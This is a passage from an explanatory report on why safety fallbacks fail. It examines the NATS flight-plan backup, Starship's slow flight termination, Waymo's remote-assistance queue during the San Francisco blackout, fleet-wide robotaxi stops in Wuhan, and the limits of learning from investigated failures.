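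Before launch, the developers tested the software with large numbers of historic and simulated plans. NATS's design guide described how to deal with duplicate waypoints, but the supplier left that step out of the code by mistake. One test for each step in the guide would have found the omission. NATS argues, correctly, that nobody could have been expected to predict the combination that caused the failure, which needed six separate features in one plan, or to test every combination, but finding the omission required neither. The panel says it would have expected a check of each step, and recommended that NATS review how it assures its software.

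Testers could have used fault injection to find the wider weakness without a duplicate waypoint, by making the primary raise the same kind of error on any plan. The backup would then have received that plan and stopped. The system would have passed the more obvious failover test, cutting the primary's power, every time.

Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should not have given the backup a plan that had already stopped the primary. NATS defends the shutdown itself, because the software couldn't determine whether one plan was bad or many were. NATS has since corrected the code, which prevents the same failure, but the panel also wanted it to explain which of its systems have backups that run different software from the primary.

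### A rocket that didn't break up

Large rockets carry explosives so that they can be destroyed if they leave their planned flight path, before they reach people. SpaceX's Starship needed this fallback on its first full test flight, on 20 April 2023, when it began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico.

O'Callaghan (2023), in *Termination shock*, reports that the flight termination system activated 3 minutes and 12 seconds after launch and that the rocket exploded 47 seconds later. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at roughly 40 seconds and called it "way too long" (MyRGV, 2023). Fortune (2023) puts it at nearly a minute. Termination should be almost instantaneous, so the system failed by any of these figures.

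The onboard computer detected the problem and issued the destruct command, and according to SpaceX all the detonators fired as expected. But the explosion was too weak to break up the vehicle. Musk thought the thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped destroy it, so it is unclear how much the explosives contributed.

SpaceX's system decides without waiting for a person. A NASA manager told O'Callaghan that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds and an automatic system takes milliseconds. The few seconds saved are small compared with a 40-second delay at the next step, during which a rocket moving at 500 m/s covers 20 km.

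O'Callaghan found no official public account of how the charges should have worked, so it is hard to know what SpaceX had tested. Tests of the computer and the detonators would have passed, since both worked. The critical test is to fire the charges on a tank as large and strong as Starship's, at realistic pressures, and see whether they tear it open. This destroys the tank but doesn't require a flight. Musk proposed a much longer detonation cord, and one engineer O'Callaghan interviewed called the problem about the easiest to fix. Another expert had never seen such a long delay and considered it a huge cause for concern. They may both be right, because a fault that is easy to fix can still show that nobody had tested the most important step well enough.

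Musk said soon after the flight that the system would have to qualify again. In September, the FAA (2023) accepted SpaceX's investigation, which listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. SpaceX also needed a licence change, which required it to show that it had made the corrections needed for public safety. SpaceX said it had upgraded the system, and Starship flew again in November 2023. On that flight, the upper stage's system detected a violation of its flight rules and fired, and the stage broke up. This is only one case of the upgraded system working when needed.

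### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledges that a backlog of these requests caused delays that added to the congestion.

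Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account. The first signals went dark around noon, and for hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to rise far above their usual number. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

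Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so 1,593 divided by 7,000 is not a failure rate. The 1,593 is also a count of stops, not cars. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than Waymo had in the area.

In this case the primary system detected that it needed help and requested it, but the human fallback didn't take up the requests in time.

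#### How delay grows near capacity

A simple queue shows why a service can cope for five hours and then break down. Suppose ten remote operators share one queue, requests arrive at random, and handling times average one minute and follow an exponential distribution, a standard assumption in queueing theory. These numbers are invented. Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars at a city hearing in March 2026.

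The team can handle ten requests a minute. If it is busy for a share ρ of its time, the average wait before an operator answers is

probability of having to wait × 1 minute / (10 × (1 − ρ))

The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing, gives the probability of having to wait:

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
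| 5 | 50% | 4% | 0.4 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 41% | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 9.5 | 95% | 83% | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 9.9 | 99% | 96% | 9 minutes 38 seconds |

When requests rise from eight a minute to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, the wait becomes eight times as long. A manager who looked only at waiting times would see almost nothing wrong until the team was nearly at capacity.

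When more than ten requests arrive a minute, the wait keeps growing. If 15 requests a minute arrive for 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend its service, the backlog grows by five a minute to 275, and the last car waits nearly half an hour. If requests then drop back to five a minute, the team needs another 55 minutes to clear the backlog.

In a real queue, a waiting car can't send a new request from the next junction, which limits the backlog. But stalled cars also cause congestion, which can lead to new requests for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free the cars in a particular order.

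#### Help that depended on the same staff

The blackout also cut power at Waymo's own facilities, so the company began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks went down too, although Waymo blames the number of requests rather than lost connections.

The city had a hotline to reach Waymo, but a city employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor eventually reached the company through its executives. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

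Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". That is a fair assessment of the driving software, but the cars were also designed to wait in a traffic lane for an answer. Smith argues that a car which pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a minimal risk condition, which would mean that the cars' own fallback also failed.

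#### Earlier evidence and later changes

Waymo says that its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages. Those outages placed real demands on the procedure, but they left the operators well below capacity, so they didn't show what would happen when requests exceeded it. Waymo could have tested this with a load drill, by replaying a smaller outage with ten times as many requests or simulating dark signals across a third of the city, and measuring how long the cars waited. Such a scenario was foreseeable. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, and in late 2024 a US government advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies.

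Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. In the queue example, if an alert had led to a suspension after ten minutes instead of 55, the backlog would have been limited to 50 requests and the longest wait to five minutes. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars ask for confirmation less often there. It has trained more hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritise problems. At the March hearing, though, it would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

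Asking operators less often is a sensible remedy if they nearly always said yes, but if they sometimes stopped a car from making a mistake, removing the check makes that mistake more likely during a blackout, when junctions are already chaotic. The share of requests that operators refused would help show how often the check mattered. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator's new rules needed to address. City officials disagreed and asked for faster and more reliable communication in emergencies. Both agreed that robotaxi companies rely too much on emergency crews to move their cars.

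### Wuhan and the fleet that stops together

On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Passenger help channels also failed. The service was suspended and later resumed. According to unconfirmed reports, the cars stopped because they lost communication and each made a safe stop in response.

If those reports are right, the trigger and the stop worked in every car. A track test of one car with its connection cut would have counted as a pass, and so would the same test on each of the other 99. The failure would exist only at the level of the fleet. (China's new standard, GB 44721-2026, had not yet taken effect.)

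A stop can be safe for one car because other drivers can go around it, a remote operator has time to help, and a crew can collect it. Each extra car that stops nearby uses up some of this spare capacity. Enough stopped cars will block the road for both other drivers and the crew.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each makes one emergency stop in every 1,000 hours of driving. If the stops are independent, about one car stops each hour. Ten crews that take half an hour per car can collect 20 an hour, so they easily keep up. Now suppose all the stops come from failures of a shared network. Every car stops in the same minute, once in 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks if the cars drive around the clock. Each car still stops as often as before, but the crews now need 50 hours to clear the streets.

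Per-vehicle or per-mile statistics therefore can't distinguish a manageable problem from a blocked city. Regulators would also need to know how many cars stopped on the same few streets within the same few minutes.

The operator could reduce the danger by letting a car that loses its connection finish a short route to a parking space, as long as its sensors and computers are working properly. It could also limit how many cars depend on the same network or server, so that a single fault stops 50 cars rather than 1,000. But a car that keeps driving without a connection is harder to stop if something else goes wrong, and a second network can share a power supply or a software fault with the first.

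To test this kind of failure, the company would have to disconnect many cars at once. It could start in simulation, then disconnect a few dozen cars on a closed site or at a quiet hour while staff practised finding and moving them. The drill should also overload or cut off the passengers' help line, since a shared fault can disable both. Facebook's storm tests, which cut off an entire data centre, are a close equivalent.

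### Successes that nobody investigates

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so these five cases can't be used to estimate how often fallbacks fail. NATS, which runs about 270 systems, classified the engineering events that required fallback procedures between January and October 2023, including those that attracted no investigation. About 91% were planned, such as maintenance, and 8.3% were technical incidents. Customers noticed delays from only two events in that period, the flight plan failure and a network fault in June.

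Two failures in 500 unplanned demands would mean a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.004, but two in 20 would mean a PFD of 0.1. An investigator's account of the August failure wouldn't show which was the case. Even the full count of demands wouldn't give a PFD that applied to all of NATS's fallbacks, because a spare radio and a second flight plan processor have very different weaknesses.

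Because investigations follow failures, it is also hard to judge the faults they find. A detailed search of almost any complicated machine will turn up something wrong. To learn whether crossed wires are common in blowout preventers, engineers would have to open up some that had never failed. They might find preventers that passed every test with only one of their four computers working. A success can also conceal a fault, as when the yellow pod's valve opened because of a flat battery.

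Waymo's account of the San Francisco blackout also leaves out the successes, giving the number of long stops but not the number of requests its staff answered in time.
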